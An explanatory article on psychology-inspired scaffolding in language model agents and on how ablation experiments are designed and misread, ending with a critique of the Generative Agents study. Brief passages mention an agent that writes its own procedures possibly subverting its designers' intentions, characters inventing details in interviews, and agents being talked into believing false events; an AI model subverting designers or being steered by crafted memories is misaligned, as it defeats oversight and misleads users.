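# Psychology-inspired scaffolding in language model agents and what ablations show

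## What is a psychology-inspired scaffold?

A psychology-inspired scaffold is the set of parts in a language model agent that are named after ideas from psychology and the philosophy of action, together with the code that connects them to the model. These ideas include memory, reflection, intention, emotion and a model of the self. A large language model is a program that continues text, and an agent is software built around one that lets it search the web, run code or buy a ticket, and feeds the results back to it. Developers have built such agents since about 2022, and many of them contain psychology-inspired parts.

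A *language model agent* is a language model that repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and receives the result. The *scaffold* is everything in the agent except the model, including the prompts, the stores of saved text and the control code. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this surrounding code a harness and writes "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The *base model* is the language model inside the agent. Training set its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and the scaffold doesn't change them. A *construct* is a theoretical entity from psychology that a module is named after, such as episodic memory (memory of particular past events).

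### What happens in one call

A call to a language model takes in a string of text, the prompt, and returns another string. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The call doesn't change the model's weights, so no information carries over to the next call. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) calls this "stateless".

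Chat programs seem to remember a conversation because they send the whole of it again with every new message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instructs developers to do this in the documentation for its programming interface. A beta feature lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a few minutes so that the developer sends only what is new, but the model still has no memory of its own.

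The transcript cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens that one call can handle, including both input and output. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of the company's coding agent, warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use up the window. The scaffold therefore must decide what goes back into the prompt, in what form, and in what order. Most psychological modules operate at this step.

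### One cycle of an agent that books a train

Suppose a user asks an agent for a train from Leeds to London on Friday, arriving before eleven, for less than £60. The agent has already run two searches, and the first went wrong. At the start of the third cycle the scaffold assembles a prompt from these pieces:

| Part of the prompt | Text in this cycle | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Book the trip the user wants. Tools: search trains, book ticket, ask user. | The developer |
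| Self-description | You cannot see seat maps. You have entered dates wrongly before. | A file about the agent's abilities and record |
| Memory | In March the user turned down a trip with a change. | A search through saved records of past bookings |
| Plan | Find trains (done). Compare fares (now). Book. Send confirmation. | An earlier call to the model |
| Reflection | The first search returned Saturday trains. Check the date before paying. | A call to the model after the failed search |
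| Observation | Three Friday trains, with times and fares | The booking site |

The base model returns a sentence or two of reasoning and a command to book the direct train at £52. Ordinary code extracts the command, checks that it matches one of the tools and sends the order to the booking site, which returns a confirmation or an error. The scaffold records the event, updates the plan and starts the fourth cycle with a new prompt.

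The base model receives the memory, the plan, the reflection and the self-description as lines in one string. Only its wording and position mark the memory line as a memory. An experimenter can delete that line and count how many bookings go wrong. This is the simplest form of ablation, an experiment that removes or disables a component and measures what changes. Some modules also act outside the prompt. A few lines of code could refuse any purchase above £60 whatever the model writes, or stop the agent from switching trains unless its chosen one sells out. Such code governs control flow, meaning which step runs next.

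### Soar, ACT-R and CoALA

The idea of building an agent from memories and a decision cycle is much older than language models. It grew out of production systems, which are sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. In 1972, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the example of a thermostat that turns on the furnace if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. To a production system, a cognitive architecture adds senses, several kinds of memory and a procedure for choosing among the rules that apply.

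Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, keeps the current situation in working memory and its rules in procedural memory. Separate stores hold facts and past episodes. In each cycle, some rules propose and rank actions, Soar selects one, and other rules carry it out. If no action is available, or several tie, Soar registers an impasse and opens a subproblem to settle the choice. It then compiles the solution into a new rule, so it need not search again if the same impasse recurs. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, single out this last step as the distinctive part.

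ACT-R, developed by John Anderson and others, makes more specific claims about people. It divides the mind into modules for vision, hand movement, memory, goals and so on. The rest of the system can access only a small buffer in each module, which holds one unit of knowledge, and a single rule fires in each cycle of about 50 milliseconds. These claims yield testable predictions. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which people practised two tasks, naming the pitch of a tone aloud and pressing a key to show the position of a mark. The tasks took 445 and 279 milliseconds when done separately, and 456 and 283 milliseconds when done together. An ACT-R model reproduced this near-perfect overlap because, in the model, the two tasks need the central rule system at different times.

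Researchers in this tradition treated the architecture itself as a theory of the mind. Anderson and his co-authors called ACT-R "our best hypothesis" about how the mind is organised, and the review article *ACT-R* (2019) describes it as "a theory of cognition that is realized as a computer program". However, Laird (2022) writes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* that ACT-R's primary goal is to model human behaviour, while Soar's is to build capable general agents, and that each project has the other's primary goal as its secondary one.

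Both architectures became less popular in AI research because, according to Sumers and colleagues, they worked only in domains that logical predicates could describe and needed too many hand-written rules. A language model eases both problems, since it accepts any text and has learned a vast number of likely continuations in training. Sumers and colleagues also treat the model itself as a kind of production system that takes a prompt X and produces X followed by a continuation Y, with a probability for each possible Y. If that is right, the control structures once used to organise rules might also organise calls to a model.

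Their framework, CoALA, classifies language agents by their memory, possible actions and decision procedure. Working memory is the data that persists between model calls and is used to build each prompt. Episodic memory holds earlier experience, semantic memory holds facts about the world and the agent, and procedural memory consists of the agent's code and the base model's weights. External actions, such as ordering the ticket, affect the world. Internal actions retrieve from long-term memory, reason over working memory, or learn by writing to long-term memory. In each decision cycle, the agent proposes actions, may evaluate them, selects one and executes it. The train agent's March booking is an episodic memory. Its note about date formats is closer to a semantic memory, because CoALA's semantic memory includes lessons drawn from failed attempts.

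CoALA is a classification scheme and makes no predictions comparable to ACT-R's predictions of response times. Fitting a system into the scheme also doesn't show that its design came from the older architectures. Fan and Lan compared ten historical architectures with eight general agent frameworks and forty-two more specialised systems, and found that many modern mechanisms resembled earlier ones but had been developed independently, with no documented inheritance.

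### Three reasons to borrow from psychology

Developers borrow for different purposes, and each purpose needs its own evidence.

Some psychology-inspired scaffolds aim to improve performance. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) cites a planner with six modules inspired by the prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in planning and decisions. The modules break up the task, propose actions, watch for errors, predict the next state, evaluate it and coordinate the rest. The planner did well on multi-step problems such as the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The evidence for better performance is the number of problems solved.

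Another purpose is to make a model behave more like a person, usually so that it can stand in for participants in social research. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline of three model calls, based on a theory that stable dispositions produce different behaviour in different situations. The first call turns a participant's profile into trait scores and rules such as "if betrayal is likely, cooperate less". The second infers the participant's state of mind in the situation, and the third makes the choice. Deng and colleagues scored each result as 1 − |a − h| / B, where a is the simulated figure, h is the figure from the original human study and B is the range of the scale. Across four base models, the pipeline came closer to the human results overall than simpler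 comparison prompts did. Some of the original studies held the payoffs fixed and changed only what participants knew. Because the score measures closeness to what people did, sensible or not, a model that reasoned better than the participants could score lower.

The third purpose is to make agents easier to understand or better aligned. An aligned AI system pursues what its developers and users intend and stays within the limits they set. Deng and colleagues use "behavioral alignment" differently, to mean a match with human data. Liu and colleagues argue that people can interpret a pipeline with recognisable steps more easily than an arbitrary design. Testing that claim would require measuring whether people predict or correct such an agent more successfully. Testing alignment would require counting how often the agent oversteps its instructions, since a higher task score does not establish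 that an agent is better aligned or easier to understand.

The aims can also conflict. In ACT-R, a fact is easier to retrieve the more recently and more often the system has used it. A train-booking agent with such a memory might forget a railcard that the user mentioned once last spring, much as a human clerk would. A psychologist could count that in the model's favour, but the traveller would pay full fare. Sumers and colleagues point to a conflict between capability and alignment, because an agent that can write new procedures for itself may gain skills but may also introduce bugs or "subvert its designers' intentions".

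### Faithful implementation

Developers can name a module after a psychological theory regardless of what its code does, so readers need a standard for when the name is accurate. A module is a *faithful implementation* if its code performs the operation that defines the cited theory and the result changes what the agent does. A module can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes compete for a small shared workspace, and that the winning content is broadcast to all of them. In *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take three testable commitments from the theory: sensitivity to content, competition and broadcast. In the agent system they audited, the global workspace module used a fixed table of importance values (0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5), so it could not respond to content and lacked the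 theory's defining operation. The system's attention module did divide attention in proportion to competing demands, but no later code used the result.

Chen and colleagues looked for the second fault by tracing each computed value through the program to see whether it influenced control flow or the content the system returned. A log entry counted only if it could alter behaviour. The pipeline of Deng and colleagues meets this part of the standard by design. Its final call receives the situation and the inferred state of mind but not the profile or the trait scores, so personality can affect the decision only through the inferred state. It is more doubtful whether a handful of scores between 0 and 1 amounts to the network of interacting mental units in the original theory.

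Faithfulness also comes in degrees, which Fan and Lan grade from D0 to D4 for each borrowed mechanism. D0 means only a shared label, such as "reflection", and D1 means a callable function with a similar role. At D2, the agent explicitly stores the relevant state, such as a record of an intention. At D3, a defined trigger causes a control action that changes the agent's state, and at D4, experience changes how the agent uses the mechanism later. The definition above requires roughly D3, or D4 where the theory is about learning, as with Soar's compiled rules. Even a D4 mechanism can lack features of the one it was borrowed from. For example, a searchable store supplies past information as ACT-R's memory does, but ACT-R's memories also compete for retrieval and fade.

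A module can be faithful to psychology without being useful. In *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) distinguish between having a component and using it well. For example, an agent with an adequate memory store may still fail to reconcile new information with what it has saved.

### Theories as templates

Many developers would say they never promised a working theory of mind. Liu and colleagues defend this position most fully. They define an agent template as a directed graph without cycles, in which each node is a language model or a tool and each arrow passes one node's output to the next. A cognitive model supplies the roles and connections, and language models fill the roles, so the design is no longer limited to the narrow laboratory task psychologists made it for. The reasons for doing this are mostly practical. There are too many possible designs to search by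 brute force, developers in fields such as healthcare seldom have the data to try, and cognitive scientists have already worked out how to divide many of the same problems into parts.

Liu and colleagues accept loose approximations as successes, though they do not argue that fidelity is worthless. Their clearest example comes from an algorithm, posterior sampling, rather than from psychology. Posterior sampling keeps a probability distribution over what the environment might be like, draws one possibility from it, acts as if that possibility were true, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule. The language model version replaces the distribution with a written summary of what the agent knows and still doubts, which another call to the model rewrites after each episode. No step applies Bayes' rule, the algorithm's defining operation, but the agent still explored efficiently in word-guessing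 games. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey, similarly defends belief-desire-intention (BDI) designs as a valuable way to structure what an agent does, even though language models have no beliefs or desires in the human sense.

One weakness of the template view, which Liu and colleagues partly concede, is that a template that improved an agent in 2023 may add little now. Many of the templates for splitting a problem into parts predate reasoning models, which are trained to work through long chains of steps and can often split up a problem without help.

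How closely a scaffold needs to follow the theory it is based on depends on what its developer claims. If the claim is only that the agent books more of the right trains, a fair comparison is enough to settle it, whatever the theory is called. BDI theory says that intentions persist until there is reason to reconsider them. If someone expects the agent to keep to its commitments for that reason, the code has to make them persist, because a line in the prompt headed "intention" doesn't ensure that they will.

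## What can removing a component prove?

Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after it is damaged. Developers reason the same way when they delete a module from an agent and rerun the tests. How much they can conclude depends on what they leave in place. The designs below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

### Removing one component

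An agent usually has several components, and its overall score doesn't show how much each one contributes. The standard test is to remove one component, such as the train agent's memory line, and treat the drop in score as its contribution. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this leave-one-out ablation. A clear drop shows that this agent does worse on these tasks without the line when everything else stays in place, but it doesn't show what the line was doing.

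In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) showed how easily that second step goes wrong. They simulated a computer chip, disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of several games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, while 1,565 others made no difference. A few stopped only one game. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors perform simple operations such as addition and belong to no game in particular, so it would be wrong to call one of them the Donkey Kong transistor. It is easy to make the same mistake with a module named "episodic memory". If bookings fail without it, the agent may have needed to recall a particular event, or it may only have needed an example of a correctly written date.

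### Removing components cumulatively

A developer can also remove components from the full agent one after another, or start with a bare agent and add them. This reveals joint effects that single removals miss, but the share of the effect assigned to each component depends on the order.

Suppose the train agent keeps a log of past bookings and a profile of the user, and both record that the user refuses trips with a change. In this invented example, the agent gets 60 of 100 test bookings right with neither component and 80 with either one or both. Removing only one component doesn't lower the score, because the other still records the preference. A developer who tests one removal at a time would conclude that both are useless and delete them, and the agent would then get 20 fewer bookings right. Cumulative removal, which takes out one component and then the other without restoring the first,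 would reveal the loss but attribute all of it to the component removed second.

### Testing every combination

A factorial experiment avoids the problem of order by testing every combination of components. If each of k components is either present or absent, there are 2^k combinations, so each extra component doubles the number of tests. Two components need four tests and five need 32, which is how many Liu (2026) ran in *More Is Not Always Better*.

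Researchers often condense such results into one number per component, the Shapley value. It comes from game theory, where it is a rule for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine adding the components to a bare agent in every possible order, and noting how much the score changes when component i joins. The Shapley value of i is the average of those changes:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

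Here n is the number of components, and the sum runs over every group S that doesn't contain i, including the empty group. Each group has |S| components, and the agent scores v(S) when it has only those components. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

For the booking log, S is either empty or contains only the profile. The fraction is 1/2 in both cases (0! × 1! / 2! and 1! × 0! / 2!). Adding the log to the bare agent gains 80 − 60 = 20 bookings, and adding it to an agent that already has the profile gains 80 − 80 = 0. The log's Shapley value is therefore ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10. The profile's is also 10, and the two values sum to the 20 bookings gained by adding both components.

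The average can hide something a developer needs to know. Suppose instead that the log lists the user's complaints by code and only the profile explains the codes, so that neither is any use alone:

| | Both hold the same fact | Each needs the other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 60 | 60 |
| Log only | 80 | 60 |
| Profile only | 80 | 60 |
| Both components | 80 | 80 |
| Cost of removing one | 0 | 20 |
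| Shapley value of each | 10 | 10 |

The two agents have identical Shapley values, so only the full table of combinations shows that the developer can safely delete one component from the first agent but neither from the second.

Removing one component at a time can also mislead in real networks. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) evolved a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders and then silenced its neurons one by one. Silencing neuron 0 had little effect, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection. When they silenced neurons in many combinations, neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value. They also describe the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion restores behaviour that the first one disrupted.

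A Shapley value also depends on what the experimenter puts in a component's place. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested all 16 combinations of an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules. An "absent" module still ran, but on a small model, Llama 3 8B, instead of the model under test. The resulting values measure what a better model adds in each role, but don't show whether the agent needs that role.

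### Replacing a component with a matched control

Deleting a module also shortens the prompt and may remove a model call or another attempt at the task. Losing an attempt matters especially when testing reflection. If an agent solves 40% of tasks on each attempt and the attempts are independent, a second attempt alone raises its success rate to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. A developer who removed reflection and the retry together would credit reflection with the 24-point gain from the retry.

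A matched control keeps the number of tokens, calls or attempts the same and changes only the content. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave small code-writing models four attempts per problem in every condition. On 40 cases that the models had found very hard, 10 programs passed the public tests when the models received information about their errors, and 12 passed when they received a placebo prompt of the same form without the task-relevant content. İşcan requires a component to outperform both the agent without it and the placebo. If it outperforms only the agent without it, the result shows that its form helps.

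The most thorough example concerns foresight. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, studied agents that do household tasks in a text game and predict the result of each possible action before choosing one. The model writes a note with its prediction, rates the action from 1 to 9 with the note in view, and the scaffold carries out the action with the highest rating. Earlier researchers had tested such designs by removing the notes altogether. Chen and Chen kept the rest of the planner and replaced the notes with other text. These are their results for the open model Qwen3.8-27B, on 1,590 single decisions and 134 complete games:

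| Note beside each action | Correct decisions | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| Neutral text of the same length | 85.2% | Not tested |
| The purpose of the action | 86.4% | 86.6% |
| The agent's own prediction | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| Predictions shuffled among the actions | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| The true result | 93.8% | 88.8% |

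A test that only removed the predictions would have shown that they added nine points in complete games, and a developer would probably have credited the gain to foresight. But the predictions didn't improve single decisions, and when the agent followed a prediction about where an object would be, the object was missing about two thirds of the time. A note that only repeated an earlier observation recovered six of the nine points. Chen and Chen conclude that the notes help by reminding the agent of what it already knows when it has to choose. Most of the evidence for this comes from one model. Gemma 4 31B gained 6.0 points from its predictions but only 1.5 from repeated observations, too little to distinguish from chance.

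Scrambled content is a harsher control than neutral text because it can mislead. The agent solved fewer games with shuffled predictions than with no notes, so comparing real predictions only with shuffled ones would have overstated their benefit, putting it at 14 points. Irrelevant content may also affect results. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a test of whether memories about a user change which news outlets a model cites, with a memory about houseplants as the placebo. The placebo had no detectable effect across six models together, but one of them, Fable, included right-leaning outlets 20 percentage points more often with it. That figure wasn't corrected for the number of tests, so it may be chance.

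### Changing a value inside the module

The most direct test of a theory is to change a value that the module computes and see whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts. Suppose the train agent stores its confidence that it has the right date, and should ask the user when that confidence is low. An experimenter can lower the stored value from 0.9 to 0.2, leave everything else unchanged and count the questions. If the agent doesn't ask more often, the value isn't working as a confidence level, even if deleting the whole module would lower the agent's score.

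Chen and Chen ran a test of this kind by reversing the true results, so that successful actions appeared in the notes as failures and failed actions as successes. The share of decisions in which Qwen chose an impossible action rose from 3.7% to 12.4%, which confirms that the model was using the information.

### Common errors

Prompt tuning is another source of error, besides missing tokens and retries. Developers usually refine the prompt with every module switched on, so after a removal it may refer to a memory that is gone or lack something the module happened to supply. In Liu's experiment, for example, the tool component included the command for submitting an answer, so agents without tools lost that too. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) deals with a model trained only on examples with certain annotations. Deleting the annotations gives the model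 a kind of prompt that was absent from its training, which alone might make its output worse. One remedy is to retrain the model without the annotations, and another is to leave them in place and shuffle the content attached to them.

Many experimenters also use a language model to grade the results, and such judges can give points for using a theory's vocabulary. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, studied a prompt based on the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas, which told models to treat each program as a conjecture and try to refute it. The judge's scores were very consistent, yet it gave 10 of 20 points for substance to an output that contained only Popperian labels. Running the programs against tests avoids this problem. Without such tests, an experimenter can at least check how the judge scores a labels-only output.

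Running too few trials may be the most common error, because agent experiments are slow and expensive. In *AgenticSTS*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built an agent for Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which one run takes over an hour and requires hundreds of decisions. The agent won 3 of 10 games without its strategic skill layer and 6 of 10 with it. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, which means that if the layer made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly 37% of such experiments. The 95% confidence intervals for the win rate run from 11% to 60% without the layer and from 31% to 83% with it. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, an experimenter would need about 40 games per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

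Cheng and colleagues say the result is only directional. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing skills, because the agent with 3 wins had a stricter prompt too. With the fuller prompt and no skills, the agent won 4 games, and the same test on 4 wins against 6 gives a p-value of about 0.66. Cheng and colleagues didn't test every combination of layers.

The agent also won 6 games whether or not it had its episodic memory, but the memory could still help or hurt. The 95% interval for the difference in average score runs from 21.7 points worse to 14.9 points better, on a scale that gives 100 for a victory. As Krishnamachari explains, a non-significant result is no evidence that two systems are equivalent. To show equivalence, an experimenter has to say in advance how small a difference would count as none, and then collect enough data for the whole interval to fit inside that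 margin. Each game is one independent observation, and the hundreds of decisions within it don't help much because they depend on one another.

Larger benchmarks have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 software repair attempts in which single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Published comparisons commonly report improvements of 2 to 3 points, which fall within that variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a 2% improvement requires about nine runs per agent, and a 1% improvement requires 36. Agents that revise their own scaffolds can require more runs. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) uses 3.4 points as the median margin in nine papers on such agents, and calculates that detecting it would take five independent runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark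 and 23 on a command-line benchmark.

### When the result and the theory come apart

Removing a component can lower an agent's performance even if the component doesn't help for the reason its designers proposed. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that draws general lessons from its past experience and reads them before new tasks on simulated websites. Removing the lessons lowered its success in all four groups of tasks. But when they replaced the lessons with irrelevant advice or strings of meaningless symbols, success barely fell and sometimes rose. The agent benefited from having something in that part of the prompt, but hardly at all from the content of the lessons.

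İşcan's Popperian prompt produced a similar result on a very small model. Given eight attempts per problem, the model solved 34.8% of problems with no special prompt, 56.7% with either the full method or the Popperian headings alone, and about 54% with ordinary programming advice of the same length as the full method. The prompt's structure seems to have produced nearly all of the gain.

A faithful component can also fail an ablation. Another component may hold the same information, as in the train example, or the agent may fail for another reason before the component can help. In *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026), a memory module added little to an agent in a simulated science laboratory because the agent kept losing steps to invalid actions. The paper warns that this "does not imply that episodic memory is irrelevant". The tests can also be too easy. Claude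 Sonnet 4.6 already solved 95.1% of the problems without the Popperian prompt, which left almost no room for the prompt to show an effect.

Sometimes removing a component changes nothing because the tests never require it. A train-booking agent with persistent intentions will book the same tickets as one without them if neither has a reason to change plans. To see a difference, an experimenter would have to offer a slightly cheaper train after the agent has settled on one.

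## What did the original generative agents ablation find?

Much of the memory and reflection design in today's agents goes back to *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which describes a simulated town called Smallville. The town's twenty-five characters cooked breakfast, went to work and gossiped about an election. All of them were controlled by gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. To make the characters behave believably over several days, Park and colleagues gave each one a memory, a reflection step and a planner. They then withheld these components and asked people to judge the difference.

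### The memory stream

A character's memory stream is a list of short English sentences about what it has done or seen, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". Each entry carries the time of its creation and the time the scaffold last retrieved it. The list soon becomes too long for the prompt, so the scaffold scores every entry against the current situation:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

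Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the entry was last retrieved. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the entry is created. Cleaning a room got a 2, and asking a crush on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how similar in meaning the entry is to a query, such as a question someone has just asked. The scaffold converts each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which point in similar directions when the texts have similar meanings.

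The scaffold then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It adds the three quantities, each with a weight of 1, and puts as many of the highest-scoring entries into the prompt as will fit.

Rescaling has a large effect on recency. The raw value falls only from 1 to about 0.79 over two game days, but after rescaling, an entry that has not been accessed for the whole two days scores a full point lower than a new one. This equals the gap in rescaled importance between the most trivial event in the stream and the most important.

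### Reflection and planning

Reflection adds more general entries to the stream. The scaffold sums the importance scores of recent events and starts a reflection when the total passes 150, which happened two or three times a day. It shows the model the 100 latest entries and asks for three high-level questions that those entries could answer. It then retrieves entries relevant to each question and asks the model for insights that cite their evidence by number. The insights go into the stream with links to that evidence, and later reflections can build on them. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (Feng, Feng and Qin, 2023) describes both steps as forms of summarising. Reflection here differs from reflection in Reflexion, another 2023 design, in which an agent comments on a failed attempt before trying again.

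To plan a day, the model receives a summary of the character and of the previous day, and writes five to eight blocks of activity. It divides these into hours and then into steps of 5 to 15 minutes, filling in the detail only for the near future. Plans go into the memory stream too. At each time step, the model receives what the character has just noticed and decides whether the character should react or carry on. If the character reacts, the model rewrites the plan from that moment. Without a plan, the model had one character, Klaus Mueller, eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

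### One memory from observation to action

Park and colleagues illustrate most of the steps with Klaus, a sociology student. He reads a book on gentrification, and the scaffold stores a sentence about it with an importance score, which counts towards the total of 150 that triggers a reflection. The sentence is then among the 100 entries given to the model, which generates questions from them, including what topic Klaus is passionate about. The scaffold retrieves entries related to that question, such as one about his research paper. From these, the model produces the conclusion that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, citing four entries, and the scaffold saves it.

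Before the next plan, the scaffold looks up Klaus's core characteristics, and the search can now return this conclusion. The resulting plan might put him at his desk for three hours from 9 a.m., taking notes for his paper. The game software then moves him to the desk.

Reflection can also change what Klaus says. With only observations to draw on, he chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he met most often but barely knew. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research.

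### The interviews and the rankings

After two game days, Park and colleagues asked the characters 25 interview questions, five each on self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions and reflections. Each character answered with the full system and with three reduced versions. A crowdworker who had watched a replay of the character's life and inspected its memory stream also answered in the character's voice. One hundred evaluators, recruited online, each watched a replay of one character's life and ranked the five sets of answers by believability.

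TrueSkill, a system for rating video game players, converted the rankings into ratings. The last column below gives an estimate, based on those ratings, of how often the full system would outrank each alternative.

| Source of the answers | Records available | Rating | Full system ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Observations, plans, reflections | 29.89 | – |
| No reflection | Observations, plans | 26.88 | 69% |
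| No reflection or planning | Observations | 25.64 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | Replay and memory stream | 22.95 | 88% |
| None of the three | None | 21.21 | 93% |

Every pair of conditions differed significantly except the two lowest-ranked. Park and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which assumes independent groups, but each evaluator ranked all five conditions, so Friedman's test suits the design better. With 100 complete rankings and no ties, switching tests would lower their statistic from 150 to about 120, still far higher than chance would explain.

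Park and colleagues meant the crowdworker condition as a check on basic competence and say that it doesn't represent the best a person could do. Each worker wrote for one character, and four sets of answers were so poor that other workers had to redo them. The low rating of the crowdworkers' answers therefore doesn't show that the characters were more believable than people can make them.

### The effect size of 8.16

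Park and colleagues also report an effect size of d = 8.16, or "eight standard deviations", between the full system and the version with no records. Cohen's d normally divides the difference between two averages by the spread of individual results. Here the divisor came from TrueSkill's σ, which measures uncertainty about a rating and was about 0.7 for every condition. That uncertainty shrinks as rankings accumulate, so four times as many evaluators with the same preferences would roughly halve σ and double d without making the answers any more believable.

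The published figures don't quite reproduce 8.16 either. The ratings differ by 8.68 points (29.89 − 21.21). Dividing that difference by the pooled σ of 0.71 gives 12.2, and dividing it by its uncertainty, √(0.72² + 0.70²) ≈ 1.00, gives 8.6.

A more useful divisor is β, the amount by which TrueSkill expects a single performance to vary around its rating. The default is 25/6, or about 4.17. Park and colleagues don't give their settings, but their ratings average close to the default of 25. On that assumption the gap is 8.68 / 4.17, or about 2.1 standard deviations. This is still a very large effect. The percentages in the table rest on the same assumption and come from TrueSkill's formula for the chance that A outranks B:

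P(A above B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Here μ is a rating and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The full system has a 69% chance of ranking higher than the version that lacks only reflection, which is a clear but not overwhelming advantage.

### What the removals cannot separate

Park and colleagues conclude that observation, planning and reflection "each contribute critically" to believability. The evidence is strongest for reflection, the only component they removed by itself. Removing it lowered the believability score by 3.0 points. Removing planning as well lowered the score by another 1.2, and then removing observations lowered it by another 4.4. They tested only four of the eight possible combinations, and none lacked only planning or only observations. Reflections summarise observations, and plans draw on both, so the contributions of the three probably overlap.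 As with the train agent's booking log and user profile, removing the components in a different order could divide the same 8.7 points differently.

The reduced agents had also run for both days with every component working. Park and colleagues withheld records only at the interview, because separate simulations would have diverged and become hard to compare. They call the resulting differences conservative, since an agent that had never planned or reflected would have followed a different path. This is plausible for planning, because an agent that ate lunch three times for lack of a plan would probably give a strange account of its day.

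But withholding records can cause problems that an agent built without the component would never have had. Even with the full system, a failed retrieval left a character named Tom sure of what he would discuss at a Valentine's Day party but unsure whether there was a party. An agent that loses access to its plans just before an interview may have similar gaps, because it still remembers acting on those plans.

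Park and colleagues never ran the town without reflection, although the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that removing it made the agents repetitive within 48 simulated hours. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) comes closer to such a test, with a different architecture. Its agents had to solve a murder mystery, and those that kept a plain list of memories did worse throughout than those that summarised and forgot them.

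The interview questions favoured the full system as well. A character asked what it will be doing at ten tomorrow has to guess unless its plan is in the prompt. Only the questions about reactions, such as what to do when breakfast is burning, need no record of the past. The ratings combine all five categories, so they can't show whether reflection helps with anything besides the questions written to test it. The experiment also had no placebo, such as randomly chosen memories, and no version with a different retrieval score, so it provides no evidence that recency, importance and relevance are each worth including.

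All of the answers came from one simulated town, Smallville, and one base model. More evaluators would have made the ranking of those answers more certain, but wouldn't have shown how a second run might turn out. A second run would have been expensive, since simulating two days cost thousands of dollars.

Park and colleagues ran no ablation on the town's social life. They gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Twelve others heard about it and five came. News of another agent's candidacy for mayor spread from one agent to eight. Without a comparison run, nobody knows whether the party needed the memory, the planner or other parts of the architecture.

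### Believability, competence and alignment

Evaluators ranked the answers by how believable they were, and a believable answer can be false. Isabella correctly recalled that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Another character wrongly described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. The evaluators could check answers against the memory stream, but Park and colleagues didn't score accuracy separately in the ablation.

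Park et al. (2023) compare their characters to Disney's and deny that believable behaviour implies genuine agency. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that the characters could count as genuine agents inside the simulation, because each one's history, abilities and surroundings shape its actions and goals. The rankings can't show which view is right, since an agent and a good imitation of one could receive the same score.

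The experiment also didn't measure whether the characters obeyed instructions or stayed within limits. In informal observations, other characters suggested a Shakespeare reading and a networking event for Isabella's party, and she rarely refused, although the ideas didn't suit her. Over time, their interests changed hers. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, caused this. They also warn that a carefully written conversation might convince an agent that something happened when it didn't. Lasting memory could make both problems worse, because anything in the memory stream can influence later plans.

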